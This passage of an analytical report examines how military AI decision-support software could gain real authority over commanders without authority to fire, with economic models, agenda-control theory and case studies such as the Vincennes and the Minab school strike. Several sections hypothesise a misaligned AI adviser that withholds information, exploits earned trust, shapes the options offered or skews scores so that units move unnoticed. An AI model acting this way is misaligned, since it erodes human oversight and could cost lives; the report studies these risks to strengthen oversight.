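| Step | Who normally approves it | Whether software may do it automatically | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing sensors | Intelligence and operations staff for shared aircraft; a unit's own leader for its drones | Directive 3000.09 does not stop it for unarmed drones, and Lattice lets a program create such a task | Which programs have that permission in real units |
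| Labelling tracks | Whoever holds identification authority | Yes, if it applies rules that this person has approved | The rules, and how confident software must be before it marks something as hostile |
| Setting priorities | The joint force commander or a delegate | It can rank targets, but a person approves the list | How the ranking works, and how often commanders change it |
| Clearing airspace | The airspace control authority, usually the air component commander, through controllers and staff | It can find conflicts and suggest safe times and routes | Whether any program may clear an artillery mission by itself |
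| Moving fuel and ammunition | Commanders set limits and priorities; logistics staff handle routine requests | Probably, for routine resupply | Which requests go through without review |
| Sharing bandwidth | Communications staff and frequency managers | Yes, within rules that staff set | Whose messages wait when a link is full |
| Scheduling sorties | The joint force commander approves the missions; the air component commander issues the order | It can draft the schedule | How much of a draft people change |

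Many of these approvals are given as standing guidance. A commander might tell the staff to watch three bridges and keep the artillery supplied, and the staff would make dozens of smaller decisions without asking again. Software that takes over some of these decisions can act within the guidance without anyone breaking a rule.

Radio spectrum is the clearest public case of automated approval. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes Project Spectrum Strike, AI-enabled software that automates the coordination and approval of federal spectrum use. Hegseth's memo, signed in September, supports the project because waiting for frequencies has delayed counter-drone equipment. A mistaken spectrum decision would rarely seem as serious as a wrong target, but a jammer or drone may be useless without its frequency.

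The same memo calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days and exempts equipment that isn't a weapon, such as passive sensors, from extensive review. The exemption is sensible for a single microphone or camera, which can't hurt anyone, but less sensible for software that combines data from thousands of them, since a defensive weapon might fire based on its output.

Scheduling aircraft involves more people than the other steps. In the air tasking cycle, the joint force commander gives guidance on the air campaign's goals and how to divide the effort, for example between protecting ground troops and striking supply lines. Staff then develop targets and combine requests from the services into a prioritised list, which the joint force commander or a delegate approves. Planners match weapons and aircraft to the targets and add tankers, escorts, jammers and surveillance flights.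 This plan becomes the air tasking order, and after the missions, staff assess them and adjust the next plan. Several cycles overlap, so one team may be planning Thursday's flights while another runs Tuesday's.

The commander approves the list and the overall plan but can't study every choice behind them. Suppose there are enough tankers for only one of two long missions. A planner or a program assigns them to the northern mission, and the southern one is dropped from the plan. Nobody with engagement authority has rejected the southern target, and the commander may never learn that it was an option. But the long cycle gives squadrons and liaison officers from the other services time to ask why their mission was dropped.

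### Does approving force keep people in control?

The Pentagon says humans remain in control because people approve the use of force. Its officials have repeatedly said that AI doesn't choose or strike targets by itself, and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The official who spoke to NOTUS added that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. A good argument for this position is that commanders have always relied on staff who filter reports, draft options and leave things out, and nobody thinks a major who prepares a target list has taken over the commander's authority. Better software may also catch mistakes. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that automatically checking targets against public maps could flag suspicious ones for a person to review.

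Critics of AI decision support argue that recommendations can amount to targeting when they arrive fast enough. Directive 3000.09 defines target selection as identifying a target or group of targets for engagement. If software finds a building, labels it, ranks it first and proposes the bomb, and an officer approves the proposal after 20 seconds, the officer has formally selected the target, but the software has done nearly all the work of identifying it. The very fast pace of American strikes on the first day of the war in Iran doesn't show how long anyone spent on each decision, because many people shared the work and staff had probably prepared some targets months earlier.

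The comparison with a human staff also has limits, because a major has legal duties, can face a court martial, and can explain to the commander why a target is missing.

The Pentagon seems right about formal authority, but the critics are asking about real authority, meaning effective control over decisions. To assess that, it would help to know how often approvers reject or reorder the software's recommendations. Approvers who do so fairly often still have a good deal of real control. If they almost never do, the recommendations may be very good or the checking may be poor, and a log of approvals would look the same in both cases.

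### What Congress has done and may do

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act creates a team to write mandatory requirements for assessing and overseeing the Pentagon's AI models, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. The section covers models whether or not they are in weapons, but it leaves most of the requirements' content to the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service therefore seems to have slightly overstated the gap when it wrote in April 2026 that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or their reliability.

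The bills for fiscal 2027 go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the draft would require human supervision of the systems it covers, a way to stop them, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The records might be the most useful part, because investigators could compare what the software proposed with what people approved. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses. NOTUS reports that the draft would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment, but doesn't explain what that judgment would involve. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the systems work, but the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

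The draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a few days earlier in a separate U.S. Senate bill, *S. 4656* (2026).

The House text addresses decision support more directly. It would require guidelines for AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The provision names operational planning, target development, matching weapons to targets, and recommending engagements. Maven and Agent Network would almost certainly be covered. A program that assigns tankers might count as operational planning, but one that allocates bandwidth or schedules fuel deliveries probably would not, unless the Pentagon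 read "materially influence" very broadly. Congress had not settled the final bill in October, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

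## What could software change without authority to fire?

Software without authority to fire could still change what appears in a commander's picture, how it is labelled, which options the commander is offered, how scarce resources are divided and when information arrives. A commander could correct all of this only with independent access to all the software's information, and most have only some of it. The software's influence therefore depends largely on how much commanders learn from other sources and how far they trust its advice.

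### Five channels of influence

A hypothetical division is defending a river crossed by an eastern and a western bridge. Its commander has a few drones, two artillery battalions and barely enough fuel. The enemy will probably attack one of the bridges. It has hidden lorries carrying assault boats near the western bridge.

People can't decide what to do about something they haven't noticed, so the picture is the most basic of the five channels. If no report of the lorries becomes a track, the commander sees an empty road. The road looks the same whether no sensor covered it or the software discarded a detection as clutter. Gaps are fairly normal, so an officer who finds a blank has little reason to suspect anything unusual. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a CSET study of decision-support software, notes that the Army's logistics status reports have a reputation for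 being incomplete and inaccurate.

The main limit on this channel is that scouts, aircrews and neighbouring units may see the lorries and report them by radio. Once the boats are in the water, people can find them without a map. Omitting something from the map therefore usually delays its discovery but doesn't prevent it. A false object is probably easier to expose than a missing one, because someone can go to the marked location and check.

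Software can change how a commander treats an object by changing its label. If it labels enemy lorries as civilian traffic, the commander sees an ordinary neutral symbol and probably never opens the record behind it. An object wrongly labelled hostile still has to go through positive identification, a damage estimate and a lawyer's advice before anyone fires on it. These checks do little to catch a wrong neutral label, because they happen only when someone proposes an attack.

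An analyst who looks at the video can correct a label such as "lorry" quite easily, but a label such as "unlikely to attack" is harder to check. Confidence scores may not help much. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence. Labels also go wrong without AI. Staff have often kept target lists in spreadsheets, and an officer with an old copy may not know that a target has moved to the no-strike list. A shared system prevents that mistake, but then everyone relies on the same copy.

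The third channel is the set of options the software presents. Suppose the commander asks for plans and gets three: send more artillery to the east, send infantry to the east, or hold both bridges lightly. All three could be sound, but the software has left out the plan to reinforce the west, and nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the think tank IAPS, argues that such software structures the decision before a human gets involved. Its list of possible failures includes a system that plays down collateral damage because an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. The order of the options also matters if busy staff tend to take the top one.

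However, people can ask for more options. In the memo's invented example, an analyst requests ways to strike a target, learns that it is about to move, and asks again for options that use only forces already in place. The system then proposes a weapon with a larger blast radius and gives a new damage estimate so that the officers can weigh the extra risk. In the river example, a staff officer who knows the western bridge could ask why no plan reinforces it. Asking such questions takes some time and some knowledge from outside the software.

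How scarce resources are divided can determine later decisions. If the western battalion received less fuel and fewer shells last week, the commander is now told, correctly, that the eastern battalion is readier to fight. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose that Maven could keep a draft ammunition order constantly up to date for a commander to review and send. They also think that dividing aircraft among missions is ideally suited to the kind of algorithm that parcel companies use. Some of this allocation happens minute by minute. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the crews of dedicated aircraft have for generations given air units new tasks as a battle changed.

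Software could misdirect only so many supplies without being noticed, because they leave physical evidence. Drivers know where they delivered, a battalion that runs short will complain, and the missing shells could be traced. But a single shortfall looks like an ordinary delay, so the staff might have to compare requests with deliveries over several days to see a pattern. Misdirected bandwidth and drone time leave less evidence. After a drone spends an hour over the wrong road, for example, there are no missing goods to trace.

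Finally, accurate information can arrive too late to use. A correct report about the lorries may reach the commander after the western battalion has moved away. Fixed deadlines can turn a short delay into a long one. In the 72-hour cycle for planned air attacks, the staff lock the prioritised target list 36 hours before the missions begin. A target that misses the lock by ten minutes may have to wait for the next day's list. One of the CSET researchers saw this slow cycle repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks when he commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

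A few aircraft stand by for urgent targets, and an observer can always report by radio. A report's time stamp also shows how old it is, if someone checks it. Faster planning software would make a missed deadline matter less, because the next one would be only a few hours away.

### Formal and real authority

In each of these cases the commander keeps the right to decide, but may have little control over the result. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Their examples come mostly from business, where shareholders have limited control over a company's directors and top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but won't if the subordinate knows much more and their goals are not too opposed.

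The economists' model has a boss and a subordinate, here the commander and the software. They face at least three possible projects, which look alike until someone investigates. Some projects would be clearly worse than doing nothing, so neither party wants to guess. Each party learns either what every project is worth or nothing at all. The commander learns the projects' worth with probability E, and the software does so with probability e.

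A commander who has learned the facts picks the best project, whatever the adviser recommends. A commander who has not learned them but trusts the advice will accept an informed adviser's proposal. The adviser therefore effectively decides with probability (1−E)e. The table shows how this probability changes as the commander becomes less well informed, with e held at 0.9.

| Who knows the facts | Who effectively decides | Probability | If E = 0.8 | If E = 0.2 |
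|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commander, with or without the adviser | The commander | E | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Only the adviser | The adviser | (1−E)e | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Neither | Nobody, so nothing happens | (1−E)(1−e) | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The adviser's real authority quadruples only because the commander has changed, since the adviser has no new rights or information.

Aghion and Tirole give two reasons for a fall in E that seem especially relevant to a busy headquarters. A boss has less attention for each project when there are many subordinates, and less time to investigate when a decision is urgent. In their model, a shorter deadline makes rubber-stamping more likely. They also argue that some overload is good for a company, because subordinates show more initiative when the boss is too busy to interfere. Software presumably does not need this encouragement, so a headquarters would lose control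 without getting the benefit.

In battle management, E should count only what the commander learns independently of the adviser. A commander who checks a recommendation against the common operating picture learns little if the same software built the picture, and might feel that E is 0.8 when it is really 0.2. A phone call to a scout raises E more than another look at the screen. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which is about research teams but discusses the same problem, argues that human approval is substantive only when the person can inspect evidence and objections, ask for more checks and override the recommendation in practice. It adds that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI.

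Losing real authority is not always costly. If the adviser wants what the commander wants, the commander loses little by accepting its proposals. Aghion and Tirole capture this with a number, α, between 0 and 1. If the commander's favourite project is worth B to the commander, the adviser's favourite is worth αB on average. Leaving out the cost of investigating, the commander can expect

EB + (1−E)eαB.

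If B is 1, E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, the commander can expect about 0.85 when α is 0.9, but only about 0.42 when α is 0.3.

In the model, both parties know α, the degree to which their goals agree. A real commander cannot observe an AI's goals and has to rely on an estimate. Because acceptance depends on that estimate, a commander who believes α is 0.9 when it is really 0.3 will accept the same proposals as one who correctly believes it is 0.9. The results depend on the actual α, so the mistaken commander will expect 0.85 on average but get 0.42.

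The same belief affects how hard the commander checks. In the model, the benefit of raising E is proportional to 1−αe. With e at 0.9, this is 0.19 if α is 0.9 and 0.73 if α is 0.3. A commander who believes α is 0.9 when it is 0.3 would value checking at roughly a quarter of its true worth and would probably check too little, which lowers E and leaves more decisions to the adviser.

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies how someone decides whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations they then benefit from exploiting the trust they have earned. By the same reasoning, a misaligned AI could give excellent advice for years and still be dangerous. Its record would be good evidence of its competence, but weaker evidence of what it would recommend on the rare occasion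 when its goals conflicted with the commander's.

A subordinate with conflicting goals may also gain by keeping the boss uninformed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate can share background information that makes the boss's own investigation easier. A subordinate with a 90% chance of learning the projects' payoffs (e = 0.9) benefits from sharing it only if the boss's favourite project would give it, on average, more than 90% of the benefit of its own favourite. An AI with very different goals would usually get less than that from the boss's favourite, so it would benefit from withholding information even if all its proposals were accurate.

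The commander still has some protection. In one variant of the model, one project looks plausible but would do harm, and a boss who can verify the subordinate's evidence approves a proposal only after the subordinate has ruled out that project. The collateral damage estimate has a similar purpose, and works as long as the commander's staff can check the data behind it. Aghion and Tirole also suggest that a late proposal deserves more attention because it could be a sign of conflicting goals. This is harder to apply in war, where the enemy's movements make many honest proposals late.

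Counts of how often bosses overrule their subordinates need to be corrected for self-censorship, because a subordinate who expects a rejection may not make the proposal at all. If the software has learned to anticipate a commander's preferences, even a strict commander might reject few of its proposals.

### Control of the agenda

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies this theory to commercial AI models and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still formally sign off. Park also compared a language model before and after the training that developers use to instil values such as honesty and harm avoidance. After training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. In another test, the training changed which groups' interests the model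 ranked highest. These were business scenarios, so the results are only suggestive about military software, but a headquarters might similarly find that rewriting a model's instructions does not remove its bias.

Political scientists have studied the power to choose which options others decide between for decades, mainly in voting. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses a group that alone can make proposals, and so can offer voters a "take it or leave it" choice against the status quo. The voters cannot hold out for the plan they like best, because nobody else can propose it. A commander who only approves or rejects the software's proposals is in much the same position.

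Suppose the division has ten launchers in the east, and the commander wants to move five of them to the west and judges every plan by how close it comes to five. The software proposes moving nine. That is four too many, but moving none would be five too few, so a commander who can only say yes or no approves the plan. If four launchers had already moved, the commander would reject a plan that brought the total to nine and accept only one that brought it to five. The proposer is most powerful when doing nothing is a bad option, as it often is in a battle. Unlike Romer and Rosenthal's voters, however, a commander can ask for a plan that moves five.

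Groups can be easier to steer than individuals. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a large flying club's vote on which aircraft to own. The researchers were club members who had preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that, in some circumstances, a person could apparently control a group's decision through the agenda alone, although nobody yet knew how wide the range of such circumstances was.

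*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three voters and four policies. The example works equally well for three officers who choose a plan by majority vote, with Z as the current plan.

| Officer | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

Someone who controls the agenda and wants W can start by proposing Y, which beats Z by two votes to one. Then X beats Y, and W beats X, each by two to one. The officers have replaced Z with W, although all three prefer Z to W.

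Ali and colleagues show that thinking ahead may not help the officers avoid this if one person makes all the proposals, chooses each one after seeing the previous vote, and has three rounds. At the first vote, the officers can work out that rejecting Y will eventually lead to X and that accepting it will lead to W. Officers 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they vote for Y.

This depends on majority preferences that form a cycle. A single commander with consistent preferences has no such cycle, so no series of genuine improvements could lead that commander from Z to something worse than Z. The result is therefore more relevant to a coalition headquarters, or to a board on which several services have to agree. It also depends on a deadline, which military planning usually has. Ali and colleagues point to earlier work in which voters could reconsider indefinitely, which severely reduced the agenda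 setter's power.

Feld, Grofman and Miller are more sceptical of an agenda setter's power. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, they find that an agenda setter can move a vote towards the centre of the range of opinion much more easily than away from it. If this applies to military staffs, an AI that controlled the options presented to them could get them to adopt a defensible compromise more easily than an extreme plan. That would rule out some of the worst outcomes, though a compromise might still leave the western bridge short of troops.

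### How one wrong score moves two units

Software that assigns units to tasks often scores each possible pairing and looks for the plan with the highest total. Suppose the division has two units to guard its two bridges, and each score is the chance that a unit would hold a particular bridge if the enemy attacked.

| | Task A: western bridge | Task B: eastern bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
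| Unit 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The best plan sends unit 1 to the western bridge and unit 2 to the eastern one, for a total of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. The opposite plan gives 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. Suppose the software receives 0.65 instead of 0.8 as unit 1's score for the western bridge, perhaps because of an outdated maintenance record. The best plan now appears to total 1.25, so the software chooses the opposite plan. The units swap bridges, even though unit 2's scores were correct, and the true total falls from 1.4 to 1.3.

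The wrong score was too low by 0.15, which is more than the loss. Lowering one score by d can never cause a loss greater than d, however many units and tasks there are. The error makes the best plan look worse by at most d and doesn't make any other plan look better than it is, so if the software chooses another plan, that plan's true total must be within d of the best. In this example, the loss would still be only 0.1 if the software received a score of zero.

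The bound supports the view that human approval keeps forces under control. An error in one score has to be large to do much damage, and large errors tend to look odd. If a healthy unit suddenly has a score of 0.1, someone will probably call to ask what happened. A score of 0.65 would raise few questions, but an error of that size can never cause a loss of more than 0.15.

However, the bound does not limit how many units move. An AI might aim to move unit 1 away from the western bridge, regardless of the total score. It would then fully achieve its aim while lowering the division's score by only 0.1, which the staff might never notice. Close decisions are the easiest to change, and they are also the ones in which a wrong choice looks most reasonable. Swapping the two units required no approval from anyone with engagement authority.

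Leaving out a task can lower the total much more than misjudging a score. If the western bridge is missing from the list, the software sends unit 1 to the eastern bridge and leaves unit 2 idle. The true total drops to 0.7, half of what it could have been. The omission has the same effect as setting two scores to zero. This is one reason to worry more about missing information than about slightly wrong numbers.

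Small errors can also add up. When several scores are wrong, the loss cannot exceed the sum of the errors, but that sum grows with their number. Suppose an army has 100 pairs of units like this one, and one score in each pair is too low by 0.15. The software would send all 200 units to the wrong places, and the total would fall from 140 to 130, or about 7%. Honest mistakes would also cause losses, but they would usually move units in no particular direction, while deliberate ones could all draw forces away from the same river. Someone checking the pairs one at a time might not notice, since each decision would look like a close call.

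The effects of a sustained error can persist after the error is corrected. If unit 1 spends ten days at the eastern bridge, it will dig positions there and get to know the ground, which might raise its true score for that bridge from 0.7 to 0.85. The swapped plan would then be worth 1.45, more than the original 1.4, so even with the error corrected, the software would rightly recommend that the commander leave everyone in place.

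Timing matters because the scores describe an average day. The swap makes the eastern bridge safer by 0.1 and the western bridge weaker by 0.2, so the software calculates a net loss of 0.1. If the enemy attacks only in the west that night, the improvement in the east doesn't help, and the division's chance of holding the western bridge falls from 0.8 to 0.6. That loss of 0.2 is larger than the original error of 0.15. The bound still holds for the software's total score, but that total gives both bridges equal weight, even though only the western one matters that night.

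## How often do people catch a wrong picture or a bad recommendation?

Armed forces rarely publish the mistakes that their staff correct before anyone fires, so outsiders don't know how often people catch a wrong picture in real operations. In the most relevant recent experiment, West Point cadets followed an AI's wrong advice about 8% of the time, but the task was simple and they could check the answer themselves. In real cases, people have caught false alarms by consulting a source that did not share the error, or because the alarm looked odd. These cases are less reassuring than the experiment, though, because people have also missed errors even when somebody nearby had the right information.

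### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used, while the ship's crew were fighting Iranian gunboats. The crew came to believe the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. About seven minutes after it took off, Captain Will Rogers ordered the crew to fire two missiles.

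The ship's Aegis combat system, however, recorded the airliner climbing steadily and continuously transmitting a civilian code, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. Several of the crew nevertheless reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14s. The official inquiry, Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), concluded that Aegis "was working exceptionally well", although its displays could have been clearer (quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*). To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, operators had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen.

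A mix-up over track numbers may explain part of the mistake. The frigate USS Sides was also tracking the airliner, and each ship had given it a different number. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the Aegis software matched the two tracks, kept the Sides's number, 4131, and reassigned the Vincennes's old number, 4474, to a US Navy jet. Rogers asked what 4474 was doing and was told it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of the jet, but the airliner was climbing and flying at about 360 knots. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, treats the mix-up as one possible explanation. It would not explain why the crew reported a military code.

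David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, saw the aircraft climbing gradually, detected none of the electronic emissions typical of an F-14, and correctly judged that it was a civilian airliner. But he did not pass this judgement on, because he assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture with Aegis.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the Vincennes as an example of people wrongly rejecting a computer's output. It says Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. This is a little too simple, because Aegis supplied an altitude and a code, and people still had to work out what these meant. The one captain who worked it out kept quiet because he trusted Aegis too much.

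Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody faced disciplinary action.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

In 2003, the software in the US Army's Patriot air-defence system made the first mistake and its operators accepted it. In the early hours of 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both of its crew. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Such a missile would have been heading for the battery, so the rules let the operators fire in self-defence.

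The software had done roughly what its designers intended. They had given it a very broad description of anti-radiation missiles, based on the many types available around the world, and the Tornado's descent fit it. The British Board of Inquiry thought a narrower description, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, would have been better. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had also failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it had seemed to the crew to be working normally.

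The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with more time spent on generic threats than on recognising false alarms. The Board judged that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry also lists the battery's "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that it was working without its normal links to other units. The crew therefore had little chance to ask anyone else what they saw.

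The Register (2004) quotes a description of the crew as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions". But *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. Both findings could be right, since procedures that required crews to trust the system would have led to the same result with a more careful crew.

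About ten days later, another Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The system had again mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the two accidents to an error in an automated aid combined with an established practice of defaulting to automated settings.

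### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber force. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. Meanwhile, officers contacted the radar and satellite stations that should have detected the missiles, learned that none had, and decided within minutes that the alarm was false. Data from a test scenario had got into the computers that ran the live warning system.

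The scenario was written to resemble a real attack, so officers could not have relied on it looking strange. They could tell it was false because the stations' own reports reached them without passing through the faulty computers. NORAD later built a separate facility for such tests.

On 26 September 1983 the computers at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for a rocket's flame.

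Petrov had less to go on than the officers at NORAD. Ground radars showed nothing, but missiles would not have come within their view for several more minutes. Most of what people know about that night comes from Petrov's later interviews, in which he gave two main reasons for doubting the alarm: the warning system was new and had known flaws, and nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also admitted that he had been far from certain. His reasoning would not have worked if the computers had shown several hundred missiles.

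### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the Pentagon's investigation had been nearly complete for months. Most public information about it therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously, especially in a Bloomberg article that the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

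The target data was wrong long before the war. The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that by about 2017 the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database, which continued to list the site as military.

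In March The New York Times (2026) reported that Central Command created the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds that targeting staff used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. But the 2018 image clearly shows a playground, so the imagery may have been older or less detailed than reported.

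The commanders may have had a more direct warning. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a July CNN report that the Pentagon's databases had flagged some Iranian target records as outdated and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved strikes on some of these targets anyway. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. If they are right, commanders overrode a valid software warning.

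Other checks were weak or missing. The Pentagon had cut most of its staff for preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team, which had gone from ten people to one, did not review the site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have exposed the mistake. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, told The Intercept (2026) that operations commonly relied on outdated imagery, but that the first images and intelligence on a target are only the start of the work. In September United Nations investigators concluded that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

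The public evidence does not show that an AI mistook the school for a base. The wrong label was already in the intelligence database when staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets. The site was among the targets recommended for the first day, but it is unclear from published accounts whether an algorithm or a person put it there. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

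Still, AI seems to have affected how people checked the target. The officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody seems to know why they expected this, and Palantir says that finding such faults is not its responsibility. Maven also cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. A slower process would have given staff more time to find the analyst's note, though they might still have missed it.

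Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. It could have helped a lot in Minab, where the necessary information existed but nobody had put it together. The function also gives staff a better reason to expect Maven to do the checking.

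### Experiments on people who get advice from AI

In one of the largest experiments on automation bias, published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant looked at partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether the aircraft were friendly or hostile. An adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

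Participants changed their answers in about 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People may therefore rely on AI more once they know a little about it, then become more selective once they know a lot.

Other effects were fairly small. Harder images raised the rate at which participants switched their answers after AI advice by 3.5 percentage points, and telling them that the AI had been extensively tested raised it by 1.7 points. All these figures include people who correctly abandoned a wrong answer, so they measure willingness to follow advice, not failure to catch mistakes.

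In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. They also analyzed right and wrong advice separately, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. With so few cadets, their true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 12%.

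The cadets' training might explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish this because the cadets also did much better in the practice rounds and knew more about AI. The researchers had also surveyed the public earlier, in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and got AI advice in 44% of them, there would be about 519 trials with advice, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, and it would have counted cadets who kept that answer as rejecting the advice.

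The 8.3% is hard to apply to a headquarters. The cadets had a guide to check against and no other tasks, and the AI was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more errors of this kind when their software is consistently accurate, as a good military system should be. But an experienced officer with ten minutes to study a video may do much better than a cadet with ten seconds.

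The strongest evidence of too little trust comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested a close copy of a real AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that participants were averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage. According to what appears to be the researchers' own summary (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. More detailed information removed this gap. The researchers found no automation bias in this setting, though they warn that it is a single study with clear limitations.

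This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. It does not show how well they spot errors, because soldiers who approve fewer of the software's proposals may be rejecting good ones. If the AI that makes a recommendation also supplies the extra detail, that detail could win approval for bad recommendations as well as good ones.

Reports from the war in Gaza seem to conflict with these results. The study mentions reports that Israeli operators approved suggestions from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide. They think the approvals reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, operators may have been sceptical, but the commanders' policy left them little room to act on their doubts.

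Surveys of more senior officers mostly measure attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and found that their trust in AI depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. Officers with sensible views about when to trust AI can still miss a mistake when they are tired.

### What separates the catches from the misses

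| Case | Time to decide | Independent source | What people expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
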